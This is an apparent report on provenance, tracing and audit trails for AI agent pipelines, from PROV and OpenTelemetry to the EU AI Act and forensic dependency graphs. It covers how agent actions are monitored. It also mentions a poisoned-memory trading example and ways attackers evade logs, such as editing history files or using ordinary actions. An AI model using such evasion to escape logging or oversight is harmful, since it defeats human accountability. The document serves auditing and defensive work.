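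The main objection to PROV is that it has no equivalent of Support or Contradict. The owner could learn from a perfect PROV record that the risk agent read the memo and produced a flag, but not whether the memo justified the flag. PROV lets designers add their own types and attributes as long as they preserve the meaning of the existing terms. Adding contradiction as a special kind of influence would break this condition. The current delivery records contradict the memo but influenced nothing in the run, because no agent read them.

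A better solution within PROV is to record the judgement as an entity. If a reviewer finds that the delivery records contradict the memo, the record can attribute that finding to the reviewer and show that a checking activity used both documents and generated the finding. Other companies' software could then trace who made the finding and which documents it came from. However, the software could not use the finding to determine, for instance, which flags were no longer supported unless the companies also agreed on what a contradiction implies.

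The missing relations are a reason to extend PROV, not to abandon it. Loose definitions in the part that everyone already shares may cause more trouble. Because PROV leaves the conditions for derivation open, one company might use `wasDerivedFrom` only where software has matched copied text, while another uses it for everything in a model's context. Both records would be valid, but the same link would mean two different things in a merged graph. Wang and colleagues describe Derive as keeping PROV's meaning, but they also make it transitive, so if the flag derives from the memo and the memo from the spreadsheet, the flag derives from the spreadsheet. PROV's rules don't include this inference. Companies that want to exchange records of their agents' decisions would have to agree on when to assert a derivation, and label each one as inferred or declared.

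## What tracing tools record when agents run

PROV describes records that already exist. To create records of a pipeline's runs, companies mostly use tracing software, which engineers developed to find slow or broken steps in ordinary programs. It can save nearly everything that passes between the agents, but its usual settings leave out most of what the wholesaler's owner would want to read.

### How software builds a trace

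At the start of a run, the tracing software generates a random trace ID. Every span in the run records that ID and its own span ID. Every span except the first also records the span ID of its parent, the operation that started it. Software can later collect all the spans with the same trace ID and use the parent IDs to arrange them in a tree.

When an operation starts another one in a different program, it has to send the IDs with the request. Programs usually do this with Trace Context, another W3C standard. It puts the trace ID and the caller's span ID in a header, a line of extra information attached to a web request. The receiving program gives its spans the same trace ID and records the caller's span as their parent. If a program along the way drops the header, the next one starts a new trace, and the operations end up in two separate trees.

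For the cancelled contract, the tree might look like this, with invented times in seconds:

```

start    length
purchasing run                            0.0    1510.0
├─ invoke_agent monitoring                0.0       7.5
│  ├─ chat model-a                        0.0       1.8
│  ├─ execute_tool read_spreadsheet       1.8       0.3
│  ├─ chat model-a                        2.1       4.2
│  ├─ execute_tool write_memory           6.3       0.1
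│  └─ chat model-a                        6.4       1.1
├─ invoke_agent risk-1                    7.5       3.9
│  ├─ chat model-a                        7.5       1.2
│  ├─ execute_tool read_memory            8.7       0.1
│  └─ chat model-a                        8.8       2.6
├─ invoke_agent risk-2 (same steps)       7.5       4.1
├─ invoke_agent planning                 11.6       5.2
│  └─ chat model-a                       11.6       5.2
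├─ manager approval                      16.8    1490.0
└─ invoke_agent execution              1506.8       3.2
   ├─ chat model-a                     1506.8       1.4
   ├─ execute_tool cancel_contract     1508.2       0.7
   └─ chat model-a                     1508.9       1.1
```

Each `chat` line is one model call. The approval took almost 25 minutes to arrive, but the tree doesn't show how much of that time the manager spent reading.

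### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Operation names such as `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool` come from OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, which standardize the names of operations and fields so that one vendor's software can read another's traces. OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI agents. In late August, the conventions still had "Development" status and no official release.

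Names have also changed. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. Existing recording software is supposed to keep the old names unless its user chooses the new ones, so traces from one pipeline may contain both.

The version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* from before the move assigns each field a requirement level. The table applies these levels to two of the monitoring agent's spans, the tool call that read the spreadsheet and the model call after it, which produced the memo.

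| Information | Field | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool call** | | | |
| Tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` | `read_spreadsheet` | Recommended |
| Call ID | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_81` | Recommended if available |
| Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | `deliveries.xlsx` | Opt-in |
| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | The stale delivery rows | Opt-in |
| **Model call** | | | |
| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | `model-a` | Required if available |
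| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | `model-a-2026-09-14` | Recommended |
| Standing instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | "Report late suppliers" | Opt-in |
| Rest of the prompt | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Earlier messages and the delivery rows | Opt-in |
| Output | `gen_ai.output.messages` | A call to `write_memory` with the 9% memo | Opt-in |
| Tokens in | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 1,840 | Recommended |
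| Tokens out | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 95 | Recommended |

Every span also has a start and end time. Opt-in fields are empty by default, so the owner would learn that the monitoring agent read a spreadsheet and then wrote something to memory, but not which spreadsheet it read or what it wrote. The 9% figure would not appear in the trace.

OpenTelemetry leaves this content out by default because it is often sensitive and large. Storing it can be expensive, and privacy rules may apply. A company that wants the content can put it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the second option for large or sensitive production systems. This lets the company restrict access to the content more tightly than access to the timings, but the reference is useless once someone deletes the stored text.

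Recording the list of tools available to the model is also opt-in. Without that list, the owner can't tell whether the monitoring agent lacked a tool for opening the current delivery records or had one and didn't use it.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add the agent's name, ID and version when available. The version helps only if the company changes it whenever the agent changes. If somebody added the line about reducing the number of suppliers but left the version at 1.0.0, spans from before and after the edit would look the same.

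### Where the recording software sits

Developers have to add code to each framework (the software that runs the agents) to record the spans that the conventions describe, and maintain that code as the framework changes. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), this takes so much engineering time that the project is testing whether AI agents can write much of the code, with engineers reviewing the plan and the result.

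A tool's position in the pipeline determines what it can capture. TrueFoundry's AI Gateway, a program that a company's model requests pass through, can record the model requested, the model that answered, the time taken and the tokens used, without changes to the agents. Wang notes that the gateway does not capture tools that run on the agent's side, local planning and retrieval, or any model call that bypasses it. In the wholesaler's case, a gateway would not record the agent opening the spreadsheet, but the delivery rows would still pass through it as part of the next request to the model.

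TrueFoundry's other product, TrueForge, runs the loop of model calls and tool calls itself. It produces events for model messages, tool responses and approvals, so it could record the steps that the gateway misses. A company would have to match these events with the gateway's spans to get a single record of a run.

The two tools also handle content differently from the OpenTelemetry default. TrueForge's events include the model's messages. The gateway's exported traces can contain inputs and outputs, but a setting removes them while keeping the token counts, timings and model details. Two companies with "full tracing" may therefore hold very different evidence, depending on their tools and settings.

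Model providers have also started to supply traces. In October 2026, Anthropic launched a public beta that exports OpenTelemetry traces from its developer platform, including its managed agents, to developers' existing monitoring tools (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). A pipeline that uses models from several providers would still need a common trace ID to join their records.

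### What a parent pointer leaves out

A parent pointer records which operation started another. In the tree above, the planning agent's span points to the purchasing run because the program in charge of the run started the agent. It doesn't point to the risk agents, even though their flags were in the planning agent's context, or to whoever wrote the instruction to reduce the number of suppliers. The tree would look the same if the planning agent had ignored both flags.

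The tree also doesn't show how the memo reached the risk agent. The monitoring agent's `write_memory` span and the risk agent's `read_memory` span are on separate branches, and no pointer connects them. They share a trace ID here, but if the monitoring agent had run the night before as a separate job, its spans would belong to a different trace, and a search of the purchasing trace would find the memo but not its origin.

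Developers can repair this break. When an agent writes to shared memory, the software can save the trace ID and span ID with the entry. When another agent reads the entry, the software can add a span link, which is OpenTelemetry's way of connecting a span to one that isn't its parent. The owner could then get from the flag to the memo to the spreadsheet.

Within a single agent, software can use the tool call's ID in a similar way. In OpenTelemetry's format, the ID can appear in the model's output, the tool's span, and the message that returns the result to the model. If the company records message content, software can match the IDs and list every later model call that had the spreadsheet's rows in its context. In the previous section's terms, these are instrumented Use links.

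### What is often missing

Even a company that turns on every field may have an incomplete record. One reason is that many companies use models that run on the provider's computers, and the provider can update a model without telling them. A company may therefore be running a different version from the one it approved. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, discusses the problem of unannounced updates. The field that records which model answered can reveal an update only if the provider gives each version its own name.

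A record of the exact model version matters most when somebody repeats a decision to check it. Ren and colleagues describe tests in Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) in which leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs between 50% and 96% of the time. If the wholesaler's planning agent gave a different recommendation on a second run, the cause might be chance or a new version of the model, and a trace that omitted the exact version would not help a reviewer tell which.

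The recorded context may also be shorter than what the model received, because OpenTelemetry allows recording software to cut or filter messages and some storage systems limit the size of a field. In compaction, the agent's own software replaces a long history with a summary before sending it to the model, so an accurate trace will contain the summary. An investigator who reconstructs the context from all the earlier messages will then include text that the model did not receive at that step.

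Some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. According to Greptime, version 1.41 of the conventions added a count of reasoning tokens, so a trace may show that the planning agent's model produced 3,000 tokens of reasoning but include none of the text. The wholesaler can't recover that text by changing its tracing software, because the provider doesn't send it.

Whole traces can also be missing, because busy systems often keep only a sample to save money. If the wholesaler's software keeps one trace in ten, chosen at random, the owner has a 10% chance of finding the trace of the run that cancelled the contract. If the monitoring agent's run has a separate trace, the chance of finding both is 1%.

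Tracing software should ideally keep every run that did something important, but software that decides what to keep at the start of a span can't tell which runs those will be. OpenTelemetry lists five fields that a model call's span should have from the start because they can affect this decision: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of them indicates that a contract is about to be cancelled. Software that decides after the run is over can keep every cancellation, but it has to hold all the spans until then, including during the manager's 25 minutes.

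Companies also delete old traces, and the conventions let them choose when. The law sets a minimum retention period for some systems, but an entry in shared memory can outlast any fixed period. An agent might read the 9% memo a year after it was written, when the company has already deleted the trace of the run that produced it. A company can avoid this by keeping each run's trace for as long as anything the run produced is still in use.

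Finally, a trace usually covers only one company's systems. If the wholesaler had hired another firm's agent to assess suppliers, the wholesaler's trace would contain one span with the request, the answer and the time between them. The other firm may have a more detailed trace, but the two can be combined only if that firm accepts the wholesaler's trace ID and shares its spans.

### Agent protocols and proposed audit formats

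The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, can carry Trace Context IDs across such a boundary. OpenTelemetry has conventions for passing these IDs and for recording spans on both sides of an MCP connection, but Wang cautions that not every MCP implementation produces these spans. If both sides produce them and the tool's owner shares its half of the trace, an auditor can follow a request into the tool's own system.

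Matching IDs don't show who authorized a request. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue that Trace Context needs extra fields to record who is acting, for whom, and with what authority at that moment. Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The IETF has not adopted the draft, which was due to expire on 19 November 2026 unless updated.

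Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that users, agents and outside services each record their own part in an interaction, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's version alone. There would be four types of record:

- interactions, such as prompts and approvals
- actions, recorded at the point where they took effect
- delegations of authority from one party to another
- changes in authority over time, such as a new approval or a withdrawn permission

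For the wholesaler, the supplier's ordering system would record the cancellation as it arrived, and a delegation record would show whether the execution agent had permission to send it. PROV's `actedOnBehalfOf` relation does not specify whether the agent had that permission.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a second unadopted draft, specifies a format for individual log records. Each record must include the agent's ID and version, the type of action, the outcome and the time. The model's name is optional. Each record also has a parent field, but this identifies the previous record in the session, so it gives the order of events and not which operation started which. The first version of the draft, from March 2026, doesn't allow branches within a session, so the two risk agents, which run in parallel, would need separate sessions, with a record of the handover pointing to each.

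To protect privacy, Sharif stores inputs and outputs as hashes, which are short codes calculated from a text. Anyone with a copy of the memo could calculate its hash and compare it with the record. Nobody could recover the memo from the hash, so the owner would need to get the text from somewhere else. The draft also links each record to the one before it by a hash. This can show that nobody altered a record, but not that the log is complete or explains the decision.

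The August revision adds a field showing whether the software wrote a record before, during or after the action. If an agent refers a decision to a person, the software must record the referral before the action. This helps with approvals because a log entry written after the cancellation could not prove that the agent had waited for the manager.

### What studies of trading agents record

Ren and colleagues set a simple test for records: can a reviewer reconstruct a single decision from them, without relying on the agent's explanation? They look for five things:

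1. inputs with the times at which they were available
2. the agent's reasoning
3. a link from each order to the intention or authorization behind it
4. the version and settings of the model
5. any human intervention

None of the classified studies records all five kinds of evidence, and the most complete record three. Alpha Arena, in which AI models traded cryptocurrency contracts with real money, recorded inputs, reasoning and the link between each order and the intention behind it. Authority-Inference Separation, a design in which ordinary code must approve each trade, records authorizations, human approvals and the version of the policy in force. Reasoning text and timestamped inputs are the most common kinds of evidence, while human interventions are among the rarest.

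These are research studies, so the results don't show what trading firms keep in their logs. A single coder classified the studies, often from summaries, and Ren and colleagues call the codes provisional. The coding also requires more than the presence of a field. A study that names its model gets credit for recording the version only if it uses that information to explain the agent's behaviour.

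The survey's fictional example lacks the same kind of link as the wholesaler's pipeline. On Day 1 an agent reads a falsified headline about NVIDIA and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys shares on Day 3 and again on Day 5. The designs in the closest studies could show the reasoning on Day 3 and the order on Day 5, but not the stored belief that connects them. Ren and colleagues found no design that records which later decisions relied on which belief. They propose linking each belief to its source and each order to the beliefs in its context, much as span links would connect the wholesaler's memo to the flags.

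Other errors can be found only by checking outside records. By Day 9, the agent's own books show 3,000 NVIDIA shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800 because the second order was only partly filled. Few of the studies check their agents against such records.

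## Decision provenance as a means of accountability

Singh and colleagues proposed decision provenance as a way to hold people and organizations to account, whereas engineers keep traces mainly to find faults in their own software. They use "accountability" to mean working out who is responsible for an event and who owes whom an explanation of it. Normally only people and organizations can be accountable in this sense, so the candidates for the cancelled contract include the manager, the wholesaler and the companies that supplied the agents, but not the agents.

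### The proposal

Singh and colleagues wrote in 2018 about cities and homes full of connected sensors, where one company's output becomes another's input. Once data passes between companies, its origin is usually hard to see, and a faulty sensor can cause disruption far away with nothing to link the disruption to the sensor. They therefore want each organization to record where its data came from, how it processed the data and where it sent it next, along with the legal entities involved and any relevant actions by staff.

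Suppose a warehouse company compiles the wholesaler's deliveries spreadsheet, and the wholesaler passes its late-delivery figures to a rating service that other buyers consult. Records of what led up to the cancellation would identify the warehouse company as the source of the spreadsheet, and later records would show that the 9% figure had reached the rating service, so somebody could correct it there too.

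The same records can prevent errors. Singh and colleagues suggest that software could check provenance before a step runs, and reject data that has expired or come through an unreliable source. Such a check might have saved the contract if the spreadsheet had carried an expiry date.

When something has already gone wrong, the case for decision provenance rests on three claims:

1. The flow of data between systems determines what they do.
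2. A record of that flow shows who supplied what.
3. Anyone who knows who supplied what can call the right person or organization to answer for it.

### Data flow and design choices

Singh and colleagues write that "data flow drives everything" in interconnected systems. This applies especially well to a pipeline of AI agents, because a model's only input during a run is its context. Without the memo, for example, the risk agents would have had nothing to flag.

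People decide where data flows. Somebody connected the monitoring agent to the spreadsheet instead of the current delivery records, and somebody decided that the manager would get one paragraph. In *Towards an accountable Internet of Things*, Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021) likewise argue that vendors, developers and users determine data flows by choosing what to build and connect.

The original proposal covers design as well as operation, and its examples include records of the data used to train a model. But even a perfect record of all the data that moved through the pipeline would not include the decision to leave out the 3% figure.

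### Who supplied what

Within one company, a good record can show who supplied the spreadsheet, but not whether its contents affected the recommendation. Tracing data between companies depends on all of them keeping honest and compatible records. Singh and colleagues concede that the parties may have competing incentives, since the records concern responsibilities "from which onerous consequences might result". For example, the warehouse company has little to gain from recording that it sent out stale figures.

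They also point out that a record can clear a company of blame, which is an incentive to keep one. Together, the two incentives may lead a company to document the steps it handles well and neglect the others. The wholesaler's best chance is to require the records by contract, as Singh and colleagues suggest, before either party knows whom the records will hurt.

Some relevant facts never pass through a system. Employees' intentions and thoughts are hard to observe technically, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, so somebody has to enter them by hand. The trace may show when the manager approved the cancellation, but only the manager can report having believed the 9% figure, or having wanted fewer suppliers anyway. A note written at the time is better evidence than a memory months later, but it is still the manager's own account.

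### From supply to responsibility

Responsibility depends on who had a duty to do what, so supplying bad data doesn't make a company responsible for everything that follows. If the spreadsheet was three weeks old and the warehouse company had promised daily updates, the company broke its promise. If it had promised monthly updates, the fault lies with whoever set up the monitoring agent to treat a monthly file as current. The flow of data is identical in both cases, so an investigator has to look for these duties in contracts, job descriptions and the law.

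Even when responsibility is clear, accountability also requires a way to question the people involved and the possibility of consequences, according to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). The wholesaler's records might prove that the late-delivery figure was false, but the supplier may have no right to see them.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, take up a general form of this objection from the media and technology scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who argue that visibility doesn't amount to accountability because people can see into a system without understanding it or having any power over those who run it. Singh and colleagues would not disagree, since they describe provenance as one piece of a jigsaw and say it won't solve every problem of accountability. Their third claim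 is true only where somebody already has the standing to demand an answer and can understand the records.

### Reviewability

Cobbe and colleagues propose designing records for the people who will have to review a decision, instead of simply disclosing more, and call this reviewability. Norval and colleagues treat decision provenance as one means of achieving it. They say the information should be relevant to the kind of accountability at stake, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to its likely readers.

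The model is administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. A court in such a case mostly examines how the body reached its decision, including whether it had the power to decide and considered what it was supposed to consider. It does not usually decide the matter afresh. Cobbe and colleagues treat automated decision-making as a similar process, which starts when an organization commissions a system and continues through any later investigation. For the wholesaler, the records might look like this:

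| Stage | Possible record | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The purpose of the pipeline and the risks the wholesaler assessed | Did anyone consider the cost of cancelling a good supplier? |
| Building | The choice of model, the instructions and the test results | Did anyone test the one-flag rule? |
| Decision-making | The trace, the manager's summary and the approval | Could the manager check the 9% figure? |
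| Investigation | The findings and any repairs | Did anyone correct the memo in shared memory? |

A reviewer can use these records to judge the decision process without knowing why the model recommended cancelling. If nobody had tested the one-flag rule and the manager had no way to check the figure, the process was bad regardless of what happened inside the model. This is useful when nobody can fully explain the model. But a careful process can still end in a wrong cancellation. The reviewer would then find nothing to criticize, and the supplier would still not know why it lost the contract.

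Reviewability partly answers Ananny and Crawford's objection. Records written for a particular reader address the problem of seeing without understanding, but not the problem of power. A supplier can't benefit from clear records unless a contract or a law gives it a right to them.

### Auditability of AI agents

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, apply similar ideas to AI agents. They ask what an auditor would need to reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action, and identify five dimensions:

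| Dimension | Auditor's question | Evidence in the cancelled contract |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The call that cancelled the contract, with its details and result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The approval, and any earlier attempts that failed |
| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the action followed the rules? | A field that links the approval to this cancellation |
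| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain of delegation that ends with the execution agent |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Signatures that would reveal later edits |

Policy checkability is the most precise of the five. Suppose a manager must approve every cancellation. An auditor who checks the record against this rule can reach one of three results: the agents complied, they violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that the result is always the third if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, however many events the log holds. The wholesaler could save every token its agents produced and still fail this audit because the log lacks an approval field. The proof covers only rules that software can check mechanically, which excludes a rule that agents may cancel only on good evidence.

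The paper's central claim, that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability", is nearly true by definition, because Nian and colleagues define auditability as the property that makes accountability possible. In everyday usage, the claim is too strong. A court could order the wholesaler to compensate the supplier for a wrongful cancellation without knowing which agent did what. But the wholesaler would need the records to recover the money from a software vendor or to prevent another wrongful cancellation.

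Nian and colleagues support their position with three kinds of evidence, one of which is a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The researchers treat these flaws as an indirect sign of poor auditability, but the link is weak. A tool that runs a dangerous command may still log it correctly, although an attacker who exploits the flaw might then tamper with the log. The scan is good evidence that much agent code is insecure, but it doesn't measure how many actions an auditor could reconstruct.

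Aegis, a program that intercepts tool calls before they run, can allow a call, block it or hold it for a person to approve, and it writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Delay is therefore a weak reason not to record tool calls, though the 8.3 milliseconds don't include the time a person takes to approve one. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It records which agent made a call more reliably than it records the chain of delegation behind the call. In the wholesaler's case, it would identify the execution agent, which was already known.

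The remaining experiment tested whether text can be attributed to agents when its logs are lost. Each agent's output carries a hidden statistical signal, which an auditor with the right key can use to identify which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. An auditor could use it to show that the monitoring agent wrote "9%", but not where the figure came from, and it works only if someone built in the signal beforehand. The same research group developed all three tools and has not yet fully audited any system.

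### Audit trails over a model's life

A trace begins when a run begins, after people have chosen the model and written its instructions. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that starts earlier, with the training or selection of the model, and continues through adaptation, testing, deployment and monitoring. It includes human decisions as separate events, such as an approval, a waiver of a normal control, or a formal statement that a licence permits a certain use. Each of these entries records who made the decision, why, its scope and any conditions. The owner could use such a trail to find out who approved the instruction to reduce the number of suppliers and what reason that person gave at the time.

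Ojewale and colleagues test the idea on a fictional bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The audit trail shows which version was running, how the bank had configured it and who had approved its release. The bank still has to analyse its logs and interview staff to find out why the customer got bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail provides an order of events "but not causal explanation". It records the reasons for approving a model or a setting, but these don't explain what the model later did.

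Nian and colleagues point out that the audit trail's event types leave out much of what an agent does in a run, including tool calls, retries and handovers to other agents. The wholesaler would need both the audit trail, for the history of the agents' instructions, and the trace, for the run itself.

Ojewale and colleagues also offer a partial solution to competing incentives. A company that won't share its logs can publish a signed reference to an entry, with a hash of the entry and a few harmless details such as the model's version. If the company later produces the entry, others can check it against the hash, but the company might refuse to produce it.

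### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some record-keeping for "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, credit assessment or law enforcement, or if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. Purchasing is not a listed use, so the requirement would probably not apply to the wholesaler's pipeline, but it would apply to a pipeline that sorted job applicants.

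The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it or markets it under its own name, from its deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Same dates |
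| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Same dates |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Formally, 2 August 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the logging duties for Annex III uses, which had been due to apply from August 2026. Many guides still give the old date. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, less than a week before the original deadline.

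The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Articles 12, 19 and 26 are in those sections, but Article 73 is not, so the general date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it. Its effect in practice is unclear, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 and don't apply yet. Operators of systems put on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply mostly have to comply only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

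Article 12 requires a system to be able to log events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its use. The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must cover the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, but they need not record why those people agreed with the match.

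Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in general no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Some reports will go to the EU's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The provider must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first informing the authorities. For a pipeline of agents, that restriction may be as valuable as the logs, because investigators can't replay a decision on the original system once the provider has changed it.

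None of these four articles requires anyone to record the reason for a decision. Article 86 comes closest, giving people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on the output of most kinds of Annex III system to make a decision that significantly and adversely affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer could keep every log the Act requires and still have to work out those main elements when a rejected applicant asks for them.

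## Why provenance graphs grow too large to use

A company can keep every log and still struggle to answer a question from them. An investigator can follow the links in a provenance graph back from the cancelled contract to the deliveries spreadsheet, but on a busy system the same links also lead to thousands of files and messages that had nothing to do with the contract. Researchers in computer forensics, who reconstruct break-ins from a computer's records, use the term "dependency explosion" for this growth of the graph until nearly everything appears to depend on nearly everything before it. Current work on AI agents builds on their remedies, all of which can delete links that matter.

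### Tracing an intrusion backwards

King and Chen (2003), in *Backtracking Intrusions*, introduced BackTracker, a tool that helps to show how an intruder got into a computer. While the computer runs, BackTracker records events such as one program starting another, or a program reading or writing a file. Once somebody notices something suspicious, it reads the log from the end to the beginning and keeps only the events that could have affected the suspicious item in time. Suppose the log has four events:

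1. The email program saves an attachment.
2. A second program reads the attachment.
3. The second program writes a suspicious file.
4. The second program reads a calendar.

Event 4 came too late to affect the file, so BackTracker ignores it. Event 3 adds the second program to the graph, event 2 adds the attachment, and event 1 adds the email program.

In a longer version of the paper, King and Chen (2005) describe a computer that they deliberately left open to attack. They noticed that someone had changed a system file, and the log for that day contained 1,204,166 events. Tracing backwards from the file reduced these to 9,825. Hiding files that programs had read but not changed left 1,014, and further filters left 28.

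Many of the irrelevant links ran through a few shared files. For example, a shell, the program in which users type commands, reads a history of earlier commands when it starts and often adds to it when it closes, so every session appears to depend on every earlier one. One of the researchers had logged in several times that day, mostly to look for intruders, and the history file linked those logins to the attack.

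King and Chen left such files out of the graph, but warned that this could remove a vital link. In a later experiment in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013), an attacker edited the history file to hide a break-in, and a graph without that file would have missed the edit.

### Programs that handle many requests

Lee and colleagues attribute dependency explosion mainly to long-running programs that handle many separate inputs. The operating system's log doesn't record which input led to which output, so a tracing tool has to link every output to every earlier input, as Braun and colleagues' system did.

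Suppose a mail server reads 1,000 messages and then writes 1,000 replies. Any reply could depend on any message, so the graph will have 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 possible links. If each reply answers one message, only 1,000 are real. Even if the server replied to each message before reading the next, the graph would have 500,500 possible links.

In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, a user spent 29 minutes reading email and browsing the web, and clicked a link in a phishing email that led to a malicious program. The graph linked the program to the Firefox browser, and Firefox to more than 200 network connections, any of which might have been the source. Timing didn't help identify the source, because the connection closest in time to the saved file was to Google.

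### Splitting a program's work into units

Lee and colleagues' tool, BEEP, divides a program's activity into units. Long-running programs usually have a loop that waits for a request, handles it and then waits for the next. All 94 of the Linux programs they surveyed had one. BEEP treats each round of the loop as a unit, in four steps:

1. It runs the program on typical tasks to find the main loops.
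2. It looks for points where one round hands work to another, for instance through a queue in the computer's memory.
3. It adds code to the program that records each new round and each handover.
4. After an incident, it traces backwards through the linked rounds instead of the whole program.

| Investigation | Links without units | Links with units |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the program downloaded through Firefox | 354 | 23 |
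| Effects of a break-in through a file server | 2,135 | 4 |
| Leak of a secret document through a text editor | 51 | 6 |
| Average for 100 randomly chosen files | 786 | 67 |

BEEP can wrongly leave out a handover between rounds. In Firefox, for example, one part of the program displays a page and another saves the file. If no such handover occurs in the trial runs, BEEP may not learn to record it, and the graph would then separate the download from its source. An older method, which starts a new unit at every network read, made this mistake on the Firefox attack. It reduced the graph to 145 links, but nobody could have used it to trace the malicious program back to the phishing email.

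Lee and colleagues found that using far fewer trial runs made little difference to BEEP on five programs. In *MPI*, Ma and colleagues (2017) nevertheless consider it very hard to make the trial runs complete. They instead have people mark a program's tasks, such as browser tabs, in its source code, so their method requires access to that code.

### Removing redundant events

Another group of methods deletes events that seem to add nothing. *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (Michael, Mink and colleagues, 2020) explains three common rules for doing so.

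The mildest rule removes repeats. If a program writes to a file twice and reads nothing in between, the second write can't add a new source, so the software keeps only the first. This loses the number and timing of the writes, which might be evidence if someone used them as a hidden signal.

A stronger rule removes a link if a search would still find the same items by another route. Hossain, Wang and colleagues used rules of this kind to reduce the number of event records by a factor of 4.6 to 19 (*Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis*, 2018). If the wholesaler's planning agent had read the 9% memo as well as the two flags, the software could delete the direct link from the memo to the planning step, because the memo would still be reachable through the flags. An investigator might then wrongly conclude that the planning agent never saw the 9% figure.

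The third rule removes dead ends, such as a temporary file that its creator deleted before any other program opened it. Network connections are temporary too, so this rule may delete evidence that a program sent data to an attacker.

In tests on six attacks, Michael and colleagues found that such methods shrank logs by up to 93.7%, and that as little as 7.3% of the evidence about the attacker survived. Combining methods shrinks logs only slightly more. *SoK*, a review of the field by Inam, Chen and colleagues (2023), reports that the best of eight methods tested reduced logs by 87.3% alone, and all eight together by 90.7%.

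These percentages are a poor measure of dependency explosion. A rule that preserves every route also preserves the false ones, so searching the smaller graph is faster but still returns the same irrelevant files.

### Ranking by rarity

Investigators can also rank events by how unusual they are and examine the rarest first. This keeps the full log, but events near the bottom of the ranking may never be examined. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (Saito, 2025) goes further and deletes common activity from the graph. Using patterns learned from about 3% of the log or less, the method shrank the search by up to about 52%.

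Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) point out in *HANSARD* that an intruder can exploit either approach by using ordinary actions instead of rare ones. Rarity is also a poor guide to honest mistakes. If the wholesaler's monitoring agent reads the same spreadsheet every morning, the step that introduced the 9% figure is among the most common events in the log.

### Why AI agents are a harder case

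An AI agent also runs in a loop, with one model call per round, but splitting the log by round removes few links. A tool result from round 2 is normally still in the context in round 40, because the conversation is sent back to the model each round. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, calculates that if every step depends on every earlier step, a run of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 links. A 40-step run would then have 780 links, even without tracing which sentence in a tool result mattered.

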